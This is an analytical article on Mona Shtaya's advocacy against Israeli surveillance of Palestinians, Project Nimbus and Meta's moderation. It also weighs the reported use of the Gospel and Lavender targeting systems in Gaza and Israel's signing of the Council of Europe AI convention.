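# Mona Shtaya on AI targeting and technology companies in the Gaza war

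## Shtaya's case against surveillance and Project Nimbus, 2021 to 2023

Mona Shtaya is a Palestinian digital rights advocate who writes about the surveillance of Palestinians and technology companies' part in it. Between 2021 and 2023 she argued that Israel tests surveillance tools on Palestinians and then sells them abroad. She also argued that Google and Amazon would strengthen that surveillance through Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli state. After the Gaza war began in October 2023, following an attack on Israel by Hamas-led fighters, she also wrote about social media companies and then, in 2024, about the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets.

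Shtaya worked in communications for Transparency Palestine, the national chapter of the anti-corruption group Transparency International. In 2017 she joined the advisory board of 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights organisation, according to BuildPalestine's *Mona Shtaya*, a speaker biography from 2021. She later ran 7amleh's advocacy and was still there in May 2023. By November 2023 she had moved to Digital Action, which campaigns to hold technology companies to account. There she managed campaigns for the Middle East and North Africa and led the group's dealings with companies.

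Her published biographies disagree about her current posts. The page *Mona Shtaya* at the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank where she is a non-resident scholar, also lists her as a current fellow of the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy (TIMEP). TIMEP's own page, *Mona Shtaya*, lists her as a former fellow and is probably right about its own fellows. She was still writing for Digital Action (2025) in October 2025, and an unofficial copy of Digital Action's *Team* page, stored in February 2026, lists her as director.

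### Blue Wolf and Wolf Pack

Shtaya's account of surveillance centres on the West Bank, which Israel has occupied since 1967. In November 2021 The Washington Post (2021) described Blue Wolf, a phone app that Israeli soldiers use there. The paper relied on six anonymous former soldiers. All six had given accounts to Breaking the Silence, an association of Israeli veterans that opposes the occupation, and two also gave interviews to the paper.

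A soldier stops someone and uses the app to photograph the person's face. The app searches a database for a match and, if it finds one, flashes yellow for detain, red for arrest at once or green for let pass. The anthropologist Goodfriend (2023), whose study *Algorithmic State Violence* is based on fieldwork in Israel and the West Bank, gives the colours slightly different meanings, with red for detain and yellow for delay. Goodfriend writes that before the app, soldiers called an operations room, which passed the details up a chain of offices, and the person waited twenty minutes or more for an answer.

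Blue Wolf is in effect a simple decision-support system, which sorts data and recommends an action while a person formally decides. The Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used to suggest targets in Gaza, are the same type of system, but this is not evidence that they share data with Blue Wolf.

A much larger database, Wolf Pack, supports the app, and soldiers can open it only on desktop computers in secure places. One former soldier familiar with Wolf Pack told the Post that it holds profiles of virtually every Palestinian in the West Bank, with photographs, family history, education and a security rating. Amnesty International (2023) later found strong evidence that both systems are linked to a third, Red Wolf, which scans faces at checkpoints in Hebron.

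Much of the data came from soldiers on patrol. Units competed to photograph the most Palestinians, including children and old people, for prizes such as a night off. In *Nowhere to hide*, her main essay on the subject, Shtaya (2022) writes that soldiers must enter at least 50 people per shift and stay on duty until they do. Haaretz gave the same figure earlier that year in *Israeli soldiers not allowed off shifts until they enter 50 Palestinian names*, in which soldiers described the quota as a recent instruction from their commanders. A group of combat soldiers had objected, one of them saying that filling the database was displacing the job of protecting people, but the commanders repeated the order.

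Other soldiers described different quotas. Goodfriend quotes one veteran who had a target of ten faces and another who had a target of twenty matches, and a former soldier told the Post that his unit had to take 1,500 photographs a week. The pressure to collect is therefore well attested, but the quota of 50 probably applied to some units at some times, and Shtaya's essay states it more generally than the evidence supports.

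The Israeli military did not deny any of this. It told the Post that "routine security operations" were part of the fight against terrorism and of efforts to improve Palestinians' quality of life, but declined to discuss its capabilities. It had mentioned Blue Wolf in a recruitment brochure in June 2021.

### The Panopticon and the laboratory

*Nowhere to hide*, which the Middle East Institute published in April 2022, makes two larger claims based on this material. The first is about how surveillance affects people. Shtaya compares it to the Panopticon, a prison designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, in which a guard in a central tower can see into every cell. The prisoners cannot tell when he is looking, so they behave as if he always were. On this view, the cameras in Hebron and East Jerusalem influence how people behave even when nobody is watching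 the screens, and collecting information is only part of their purpose. Shtaya treats the cameras as the digital form of an older army practice, "demonstrating presence", in which patrols go through Palestinian neighbourhoods just so that residents see them.

Good evidence supports the effect. Shtaya mentions women in Jerusalem who keep their hijabs on at home because they feel watched, an observation from 7amleh's own research. Goodfriend independently heard the same from two women in Hebron. One of them, called Samira in the study, had army cameras on her roof, and soldiers walked through her living room without warning to repair them. The other felt watched even in her bedroom, though the only camera was on a pole facing her front door. The essay's evidence for wider self-censorship is weaker because Shtaya extrapolates to people living under occupation from a study of Wikipedia searches.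 That study found that searches for words connected with terrorism fell after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance.

It is harder to show that Israel intends this fear, and Israeli officers describe the opposite aim. Dany Tirza, a retired general who planned much of the West Bank barrier, told Goodfriend that biometrics were a way "to find the right people, and leave everyone else alone". The women's accounts don't establish what the planners intended, but they suggest that the system did not leave everyone else alone, because it needed constant photographing and maintenance, which brought more soldiers to their doors.

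Shtaya also argues that Israel uses the occupied territories as an "open-air laboratory", testing surveillance tools there before selling them to repressive governments. She had made the same argument in late 2021 on a podcast by Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network, where her main example was Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO. Investigators had found Pegasus on the phones of staff at Palestinian human rights organisations, and Shtaya also pointed to its use against dissidents from the United Arab Emirates and Morocco.

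The example only partly supports her laboratory claim. It shows that one product was used on Palestinians and on other governments' critics, but the claim also requires that the product was tested on Palestinians before it was sold. The earliest Palestinian case she dates is from 2020, two years after the death of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, another of her examples. There may have been earlier tests on Palestinians, but the podcast includes no examples of them.

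The evidence is stronger for facial recognition. From 2019 the Israeli start-up AnyVision, later renamed Oosto, supplied the cameras at major West Bank checkpoints. In March 2022 Goodfriend found the company at Israel's largest arms fair, where firms with military contracts were presenting their products as general security tools. Tirza now markets body cameras with facial recognition to police forces around the world. In these cases experience in the West Bank plainly helps to sell products, but this does not prove that any given product was developed on Palestinians. The Jerusalem Post, however, reported that an audit by the law firm Covington & Burling confirmed the use of such technology at checkpoints but rejected the claim that it formed part of a mass surveillance programme.

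Some scholars who share Shtaya's opposition to the occupation dislike the laboratory image for a different reason. Goodfriend cites Rhys Machold, who warns that treating Israeli surveillance as exceptional repeats the industry's sales pitch that its products are "tested in the field". Goodfriend adds that Israeli intelligence units spent the early 2000s studying American and British agencies with some awe, so Israel also took ideas from abroad. This objection does not diminish the harm to Palestinians, but it weakens the suggestion that the technology exists because of them.

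Shtaya repeated the claim at a 7amleh forum in May 2023, telling a panel that "the occupiers benefit from the occupation by testing tactics and software on Palestinians", according to Human Rights Watch's *Palestinian Forum Highlights Threats of Autonomous Weapons*. Her quoted remark was about surveillance, and the warning about weapons came from a fellow panellist from Human Rights Watch.

Shtaya's proposed remedy follows from her argument about exports. If foreign buyers pay for the system, foreign citizens have some influence over it, so she asks them in the essay to press their governments to cut ties with the manufacturers and suppliers until those companies comply with international law. She also criticises the Palestinian Authority for monitoring its opponents, and social media companies for collecting data from people who have no privacy law to protect them.

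### Project Nimbus

Cloud services are storage, computing power and software that a customer rents from a company's data centres instead of running its own machines. The large providers also rent out AI tools, such as programs that recognise objects in images, which customers can apply to their own data.

Israel began planning its move to the cloud in 2019. In April 2021 its Finance Ministry announced that Google and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had won a tender worth 4 billion shekels ($1.2 billion) over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. According to The Times of Israel's *Google, AWS win $1.2 billion Israel tender for cloud services*, ministries and other public bodies would move their servers and services to new data centres, and the data would stay in Israel. The military was a customer from the start. When the deal was signed in May, Scheer (2021) reported in *Israel signs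 cloud services deal with Amazon, Google* that the project would serve "the country's public sector and military", and the Government of Israel lists the Ministry of Defense and the army among the bodies involved.

From the start, Finance Ministry officials said the arrangement would keep services running even if the companies came under pressure to boycott Israel, according to Communications Today's *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google*. Google employees were already asking management to review the company's contracts.

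Shtaya wrote about Project Nimbus in *#NoTechforApartheid*, an opinion article published in The New Arab around September 2022. Its title is the slogan of a campaign against the contract. Shtaya, like Amnesty International, uses the word "apartheid" for Israeli rule over Palestinians. The article opens with a 2004 letter in which Google's founders told shareholders they wanted to improve as many lives as possible. Shtaya contrasts Nimbus with that promise and concludes that Google, like other large technology companies, ignores its principles when profit and good relations with states are at stake.

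Shtaya argued that Israel already ran facial recognition cameras, spyware, Blue Wolf and Wolf Pack, and that Nimbus would give the same state more AI and storage. The contract would therefore "only strengthen the already existing surveillance state". This was a reasonable forecast, because a database of faces becomes more useful with more storage and better image recognition, and the army was on the list of customers.

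But it was a forecast, and the article names no Nimbus service that the army was using and no link between Nimbus and either of the Wolf systems. It also calls the deal a contract "between Google and the Israeli army", which is too narrow because the project covered the whole public sector and left open how much of the work would be military. The article does not mention the selection of targets for bombing. Shtaya uses "complicity" here to mean Google's complicity in silencing Palestinian voices, a much looser charge than the legal one of helping another party commit a wrong.

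Most of the article is about silencing. Shtaya faults Google Maps for failing to mark roads closed to Palestinians, which can lead drivers into danger, and YouTube for removing videos uploaded from Palestine. A 7amleh report had found a case in which the same political video stayed up when someone posted it from Europe. Shtaya also discusses the companies' own staff, using the example of Ariel Koren, a Google employee who opposed Nimbus and urged her managers to reconsider it. Shtaya writes that Koren "was forced to resign". The article does not describe what Google did to force her out and includes no reply from the company, so its only evidence of retaliation is Shtaya's statement and Koren's resignation letter.

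Shtaya argues for protecting such employees on practical as well as moral grounds. They build the technology and see what happens inside the companies, and she considers their testimony the strongest material that campaigners have. Blue Wolf supports her point, since the public learned how that system worked from soldiers who had used it. A cloud engineer may have less to tell, because the customer runs its own programs on the rented machines and the people who maintain those machines may not know what the programs do. Employees can testify to what a company sold, what it promised and which warnings its managers heard, but much less reliably to what an army did with the product.

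Her demand that the companies answer for the contract also rests on the assumption that they could change course. A later investigation, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarises, found that the 2021 terms bar Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access or restricting how its agencies and military units use the services. Both companies deny evading any legal obligations.

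### The platform articles of autumn 2023

In the first weeks of the Gaza war, Shtaya wrote two articles about social media companies. In them she explains what she expects of a technology company more fully than in the Nimbus article, though neither is about weapons or Nimbus.

In the first, written for TIMEP, Shtaya argues that platforms "invest resources based on their market size, not risks". She contrasts their quick action to protect users after Russia's invasion of Ukraine with their failure to contain disinformation and incitement against Palestinians. As evidence of market size, she reports that Israel spent about $319 million on social media advertisements in 2021, more than Palestine, Jordan and Egypt combined, and that 95 percent of this went to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. These figures cover advertising spending but not how Meta divides its safety budget, which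 is the subject of her claim.

The second, *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* (Shtaya, 2023), gives more detail. A review that Meta had commissioned after the fighting of May 2021 recommended, among other things, better software for detecting hostile speech in Hebrew. This was human rights due diligence, in which a company checks whether its products or customers harm people's rights and acts on what it finds. In September 2023 Meta told its Oversight Board that it had carried out the recommendation. Within weeks it admitted internally that it was not using the Hebrew software on Instagram comments because it lacked data. This case fits the market explanation less neatly than the first, because Hebrew should have been well served if market size decided everything.

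Meanwhile Meta had made its filters stricter for comments from the region. The software normally hid comments it rated at least 80 percent likely to be hostile. Meta lowered that threshold to 40 percent for several countries, including Israel, and then to 25 percent for Palestinian territory alone, which Shtaya says stifled a great deal of legitimate speech. She asks for an independent external audit of what Meta changed after the review and how those changes worked during the war. Her best argument for an audit is the Hebrew software, because Meta had reported that task as finished.

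## What was reported about the Gospel and Lavender, from November 2023

When Shtaya, who had been writing about Meta, turned to targeting in 2024, she drew on two investigations into how the Israeli army chose what to bomb in Gaza. Both were published by +972 Magazine, a left-leaning Israeli outlet, and its Hebrew-language sister publication Local Call. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, described the Gospel, which recommends buildings as targets. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in April 2024, described a system that rates people.

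Both investigations rely on anonymous witnesses. The first draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, some of whom knew certain practices only from earlier wars. The second draws on six intelligence officers who had all served in the current war and used AI to choose targets. Fortune (2024) reported that +972 shared the six officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage doesn't add new witnesses.

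Outsiders cannot check who these people are or what they saw. Still, several described their own part in the killing, and one said they had personally authorised strikes on hundreds of homes. Others defended the method while confirming how it worked, which makes it less likely that they invented the story to discredit the army.

### The Gospel

The Gospel processes more surveillance data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could, according to one source. Ynetnews describes hundreds of predictive algorithms analysing this data, which the army calls "the pool". The system then recommends a particular place to attack. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, an article for the international law blog Opinio Juris, Elliott (2024) suggests that if satellite images, phone data and informants' reports about one militant repeatedly point to the same address, the software might propose that address,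 which will often be the family home.

The targets on the army's lists fell into roughly four groups: ordinary military sites, tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and "power targets" such as high-rises, banks and universities. Sources who had worked on power targets in earlier wars said the aim was to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said every such attack had a legitimate military target. By the army's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were power targets.

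A person looks at each recommendation before the attack but, according to a former intelligence officer, "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Ynetnews describes a more formal process, in which analysts review the recommendations and senior officers approve them for the target database. Each file on a private home includes an estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill. Commanders then set a general limit on predicted deaths. Under "Collateral Damage 5", for example, officers could strike any target with five or fewer predicted civilian deaths, so a single order could approve many targets.

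The Gospel's main effect was to increase the supply of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 the new machine produced 100 a day. In earlier wars, the air force had run out of targets of military value within weeks. This time, the army attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with at most 120 a day in 2014. +972 Magazine suggests that the Gospel explains the increase, which is plausible, but the magazine does not establish how many of the 15,000 targets the system produced.

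### Lavender

Abraham's sources said that Lavender uses data from the mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers first gave it information about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which features those people shared and looked for the same features in everyone else. It then rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

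In September 2024 Human Rights Watch published a technical and legal assessment of the army's tools and identified the probable method as "positive unlabeled learning". In this method, a program is trained to identify militants using data on confirmed members and a large number of people whose status is unconfirmed, without reliable examples of people who are not militants. Human Rights Watch based this on a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. It believes the tool in the presentation was either Lavender or another built on the same technology.

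The features that raise a rating are known only indirectly. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, Unit 8200's commander, described a "target machine" very similar to Lavender, though he did not name it. His examples of features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Such signs are much less useful in a war that has displaced most of the population. One of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones "all the time" in wartime, lending them to relatives or losing them.

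The size of the list depended on what officers counted as a militant. They chose the rating above which a person became a target, and a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said they lowered it on days when they had run out of people to attack. According to four of the six sources, the list reached 37,000 people at its peak. Most of them were supposedly junior members. B. said the broader definitions also brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

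About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the lists for general use, and officers no longer had to find out why the software had picked someone. Before a strike on a junior target, they checked only that the person was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed wings have no women members. This check could not catch a man whom Lavender had marked by mistake. B., an officer, said that it took him about 20 seconds and that he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The 20-second figure is his account of his own routine, but other sources also said this was the only check.

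Officers next entered the names into tracking programs, one of which was called "Where's Daddy?" The programs followed people's phones and sent an alert when a marked person reached home. The sources said the army preferred to attack at home because people were easiest to find there. One officer added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm its technical details. It also warned that phone location is too imprecise to show that a particular person is in a particular building. Abraham's sources said strikes sometimes destroyed a house when the target was not there, because nobody had checked in real time.

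Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save more expensive ones, and that these bombs brought the whole house down on the people inside. One source said officers could kill up to 20 civilians for each junior militant during the first weeks, and another put the limit at 15. B. said the limit later fell to five and then rose again. The army sometimes authorised more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a senior commander.

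### What the figures mean

If the 10 percent error rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. Sampling error alone makes that number rough. A sample of 300, for example, would leave a margin of more than three percentage points either way, or a range of about 2,400 to 5,000 people.

The true error rate may have been higher, because a lower threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them. The sample also tested for affiliation with Hamas, a looser standard than being a fighter, so a civil defence worker employed by the Hamas government might have counted as a correct result.

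The 3,700 is also not a count of deaths, since the army did not necessarily find, attack or kill everyone on the list. The war had killed more than 33,000 Palestinians by April 2024, most of them women and children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). That total is lower than the number of people on Lavender's list at its peak.

The permitted civilian toll could matter more than these errors. In 100 strikes on junior targets, a 10 percent error rate means that about ten of the marked men are not militants. If each strike kills one bystander, 100 bystanders die, ten times the number of misidentified men. At the reported limits, 1,500 to 2,000 bystanders would die. A perfectly accurate Lavender would have spared the ten men and their households, but it would not have changed the other 90 strikes.

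Those limits were maximums, and actual death tolls could be much lower. In October 2023 the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander, according to one source. A resident of the bombed refugee camp remembered about 50 bodies on the first day, though people kept digging for four more days.

The witnesses also disagree about how long the mass strikes lasted. E. said the bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. The general approval of Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, so on E.'s account it came just as the strikes were ending. Another source said the tracking programs eventually included everyone Lavender had marked, and that this happened a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. If E. is right, Lavender led to far fewer deaths than Abraham's article suggests.

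### The military's reply

The army had already acknowledged the Gospel. In a statement on 2 November 2023, it said the system allowed "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", and quoted a senior intelligence official who said the strikes did minimal damage to non-combatants.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) was much more guarded about Lavender. On 3 April 2024 it told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and that the people in it were not confirmed targets. The military said that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that its directives required analysts to verify every target independently. UPI (2024) reported that four days later an IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

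The dispute is therefore about what Lavender does, not whether it exists. The military's denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 presentation by one of its own officers, who described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Abraham quotes the same officer explaining that his team ranked the results and chose a threshold. The officer also said that people made the final decisions, which fits the military's position better.

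The statement to the Guardian mostly describes what the rules on verification require, so it could be true even if officers acted as Abraham's sources described. The accounts contradict each other more directly on civilian deaths. The sources said the army applied a fixed number to all junior targets, whereas the military told +972 that it examined "each target" individually and did not attack when the expected harm to civilians was excessive.

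The military said that a clear majority of its munitions were guided. American intelligence had estimated in December 2023 that about 45 percent were not. A guided majority overall is compatible with the reported use of unguided bombs on junior militants.

### How outside experts judged the systems

The experts who examined these accounts had no access to the software. Elliott argues that the military is mostly describing what the tools were for, while the officers are mostly describing how colleagues used them under pressure after 7 October. In his view, an aid for analysts became a way of approving targets.

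Elliott supports this with a calculation. The air force reported striking 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time. He considers careful review implausible at that rate. But his figures leave each lawyer almost 17 minutes per target, which is hurried but far longer than the 20 seconds reported for Lavender. The army's other count, of 2,687 targets in five days, would allow even more time. The calculation makes it doubtful that lawyers examined every strike thoroughly, but it does not confirm the 20-second reviews.

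Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments below the article. He wrote that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target, that it is proper for intelligence and operations staff to work together, and that Elliott had trusted anonymous sources too readily. He thought it was also reasonable to conclude that the army cares about the law and used technology to improve its targeting. Elliott replied that few of the early targets could have been urgent, since Israel had no troops in Gaza yet. Cox is right about the limits of the evidence, but his alternative does not explain why officers who had used Lavender said they had stopped checking its results.

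Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, is more open to the technology itself. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, which RUSI published in July 2024, he argued that such tools could reduce civilian deaths if analysts used the extra information to build a fuller picture of each target. He concluded that Israel had instead used them to expand and speed up its targeting. He acknowledged that nobody could fully test the reports without access to the systems, but thought the large number of strikes supported them. He added that even if the military's description of Lavender is accurate, it would still be a decision-support system, and analysts would need to know how reliable its correlations were.

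Sylvia and Human Rights Watch disagree about the accuracy of the estimates of civilian deaths. Sylvia saw no reason to doubt them, given the quality of Israeli intelligence. Human Rights Watch had found what appeared to be operational data that the army had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the army used the data for, but the figures resembled press descriptions of a tool that tracked the evacuation through mobile phones. Such a tool could make an area look nearly empty when it was not, especially after power cuts left people unable to charge their phones. This is good reason to doubt Sylvia's confidence, at least for estimates that depended on phones and old population data.

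The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and to take all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch concluded that Israeli forces violated those laws, and may have committed war crimes, if they acted on the tools' recommendations without enough scrutiny and harmed civilians as a result. It could not document when or where the army had used the tools, so it did not tie this finding to particular strikes. It also stressed that the tools are not autonomous weapons, because a person decides separately whether to attack. Sylvia likewise blames human choices for any failure to spare civilians.

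### Later reporting

The most intensive use of Lavender seems to have ended early. Abraham's sources said in April 2024 that the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. By then most homes in Gaza were damaged or destroyed and almost everyone had fled, so programs that linked people to houses no longer worked well. None of these reasons was that Lavender's ratings were unreliable, and B. said of the statistical method that "it has proven itself". L'Orient Today reported that the army was still using Lavender in the war's seventh month, though less than at the start.

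Other people familiar with the army's practices, including soldiers who had served in the war, have since told The Washington Post that the army had greatly increased the number of civilian deaths it would accept, according to All Israel News' *IDF soldiers say AI system known as 'the Gospel' has led*. Some of them thought automation had made this possible by supplying so many low-level targets. Their accounts strengthen the evidence that the army accepted more civilian deaths, but not the evidence for the exact limits of 15 and 20.

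In July 2025 The National's *Data-driven deaths* reported that targeting officers were apparently content with a probability of 80 percent. This need not contradict the earlier sample. If the ratings were accurate and 80 percent was the minimum, many people on the list would have scored higher, so the error rate for the whole group would be below 20 percent.

Sylvia (2025), in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, repeated his main conclusion and noted that the army had still not opened its systems to outsiders. He also described a newer tool, reported by +972, that Unit 8200 was training on intercepted Arabic conversations. Analysts would be able to ask it questions about particular people, much as they would with ChatGPT.

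In 2026 critics took a firmer legal position. In June Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). It argued that an army that chooses a faster method cannot cite lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. In September the German site netzpolitik.org published *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, which presented an analysis that found Lavender itself violates the laws of war. This goes further than the 2024 finding, which depended on how officers used the tool.

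The newest +972 investigation, Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), turns to the politicians and argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. Anadolu Agency, the Turkish state news agency, summarizes the investigation in *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026) and recounts an exchange 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When Halevi replied that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to flatten buildings. Anadolu adds that the army then brought in its AI systems, but the army had been using AI to produce targets in Gaza since 2021. If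 the account of the meeting is accurate, the demand for more targets came from Netanyahu, and the software gave the army a way to meet it.

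## Shtaya's objection to Israel signing the AI treaty, September 2024

On 5 September 2024, eleven months into the Gaza war, Israel signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Eleven days later Shtaya (2024), in *Israel is joining the first global AI convention, here's why that's dangerous*, called it "deeply troubling" that other states had let Israel join. The article, published on Mondoweiss, a news site that covers Palestine and Israel, is her main text on AI targeting. She had already contributed to a programme on the subject, *Genocide in Gaza*, made in about April 2024 for Al Jazeera's The Listening Post.

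### The argument

Shtaya begins with the signatories' commitments to uphold transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, assess the risks of AI systems, and provide remedies when those systems violate people's rights. She says that during its two years of negotiating the treaty, Israel was automating an "apartheid system" in the West Bank, with facial recognition and a gun system in Hebron known as the "smart shooter". From October 2023 it also used Lavender and the Gospel in what she calls its genocide in Gaza.

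She concludes that Israel's participation exposes hypocrisy and casts doubt on other governments' commitment to accountability. She asks the world to hold Israel to account but does not name a court, sanction or procedure for doing so.

The argument does not depend on Israel having broken the convention. Outsiders are supposed to be able to learn something from a signature about how a state will behave. If a state can sign while doing the opposite of what the convention promises, and the other signatories don't object, their own signatures become less believable too. The argument does require that Shtaya is right about Israel's conduct and that the convention's promises apply to it.

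She is right that Israel helped to draft the text. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) lists Israel among eleven non-member states that joined the negotiations as observers and "participated in the elaboration" of the treaty. Media reports that Israel, the United States, Britain and Japan pressed to leave private companies out would also have helped her case. Babická and Giacomin (2024), two staff members of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of lawyers, cite these reports in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*. As a compromise, the convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, while each state decides how to deal with other companies.

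### The claims about Lavender and the Gospel

Shtaya's account of the targeting systems largely follows the +972 investigations, with some important changes in wording. She writes that two weeks into the war Lavender's "kill lists were automatically approved", with minimal human oversight. The timing matches Abraham's account. But "automatically" is too strong if it means that nobody decided on each person, because an officer still did, however briefly. It would be safer to say that the army approved the lists wholesale and cut individual review to almost nothing, though the military disputes even this.

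The figure of 37,000 also matches Abraham's report. But Shtaya writes that Lavender flagged 37,000 Palestinians "and their homes as bombing targets", which could suggest that the army had decided to bomb 37,000 houses. An opinion article in Middle East Eye more carefully calls the people on the list "potential" targets. Shtaya's sentence would fairly summarize what the sources said if it included that word.

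The boldest claim, that AI-driven surveillance and automated targeting had "killed tens of thousands", appears in the summary line above the article. Editors often write such lines, and Shtaya's own text gives no number. The war had killed tens of thousands of people by then, but nobody has published a count of those killed in strikes on targets proposed by software. The evidence supports the narrower claim that AI tools supplied many of the targets in the war.

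Shtaya went further on 25 September, when she appeared with the Palestinian journalist Ahmed Alnaouq in Palestine Deep Dive's *EXPOSED* (2024). The programme's notes quote her as saying that the people hit were not Hamas fighters but "normal civilians who were just sitting in their homes", targeted "for the sake of being Palestinians". Her own article, nine days earlier, had described the targets as "suspected militants". Many of the dead were civilians at home, but according to Abraham, most of them died because they were near someone Lavender had marked as a militant, and the army had accepted their deaths in advance. Others died because the software had marked them wrongly.

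Her charge would be easier to defend, and still serious, if it were that the army showed extreme disregard for Palestinian civilians. The army rated almost everyone in Gaza, and living near a marked man could be enough to get a civilian killed. But such disregard is different from targeting civilians because they are Palestinian. The difference matters for the word "genocide", because the legal definition requires an intent to destroy a group as such, and the accounts of how Lavender worked do not prove that intent by themselves.

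One of her mistakes weakens her own case. She writes that Israel had deployed the Gospel "since the onset of the Gaza war", but the army was already using software to produce targets in 2021, before negotiations on the convention began. The other negotiators were therefore dealing with a state that had such a system from the start.

### What the convention leaves out

Shtaya does not mention the two clauses that matter most for Gaza. Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's treaty places "matters relating to national defence" outside its scope. Under the weaker exemption in Article 3(2), a state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law.

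Choosing bombing targets in a war is a defence matter, so the use of Lavender and the Gospel does not breach the convention. Common Dreams' *Israeli Use of AI Weapons in Gaza Denounced as Blatant Violation* is therefore legally wrong in citing "treaty obligations" in its headline. But Jewish Voice for Peace, the group it quotes, made much the same complaint of hypocrisy as Shtaya.

Israel is also not yet fully bound by the convention, because it has signed but not ratified it. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 20 states and the EU as signatories on 23 October 2026. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, followed by a waiting period of more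 than three months. As of 23 October, the earliest it could enter into force was therefore February 2027.

A state that has signed a treaty is generally expected not to defeat the treaty's purpose before ratifying it. But military uses of AI seem unlikely to do that, because the text expressly excludes them from its scope.

The defence exclusion partly answers the charge of hypocrisy, since Israel promised nothing in this treaty about how it would fight. But every government that agreed to the text can be criticised for the exclusion itself. Without it, Article 16 would require a state using Lavender to document the risks to human rights and, where appropriate, to test the system before first use. Article 14 would require the state to record relevant information about the system and give people an effective way to complain. An army could hardly warn a target that software had marked him,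 but it could keep records that would let his family challenge the decision afterwards. Shtaya says Israel's conduct makes a mockery of these protections, but the negotiators had decided not to apply them to war.

There is no sign that they did so for Israel's benefit. The Council of Europe took the wording from its founding statute, which keeps national defence out of the organisation's work. The European Commission (2025) gave the same explanation when it proposed that the EU conclude the treaty. Babická and Giacomin don't think the statute required such a broad exclusion. They argue that it also gives the organisation authority over human rights, and that the European Convention on Human Rights has special rules for wartime, which would make no sense if rights stopped applying when a war began. They also report that the Commission lobbied to exclude AI made solely for defence and security.

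Their argument about the statute is persuasive, but their reassurance that European human rights law still covers defence is little help in Gaza. Israel is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the European Convention on Human Rights does not bind it.

Shtaya's objection is stronger where it concerns surveillance in the West Bank. The convention's preamble opposes "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", and the convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. Israel would probably describe Blue Wolf and the checkpoint cameras as security measures, but the national security exemption assumes respect for human rights law. Israel could also avoid the question by ratifying without including the West Bank, since Article 32 allows a state to specify the territories to which the convention applies.

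### The case for letting Israel in

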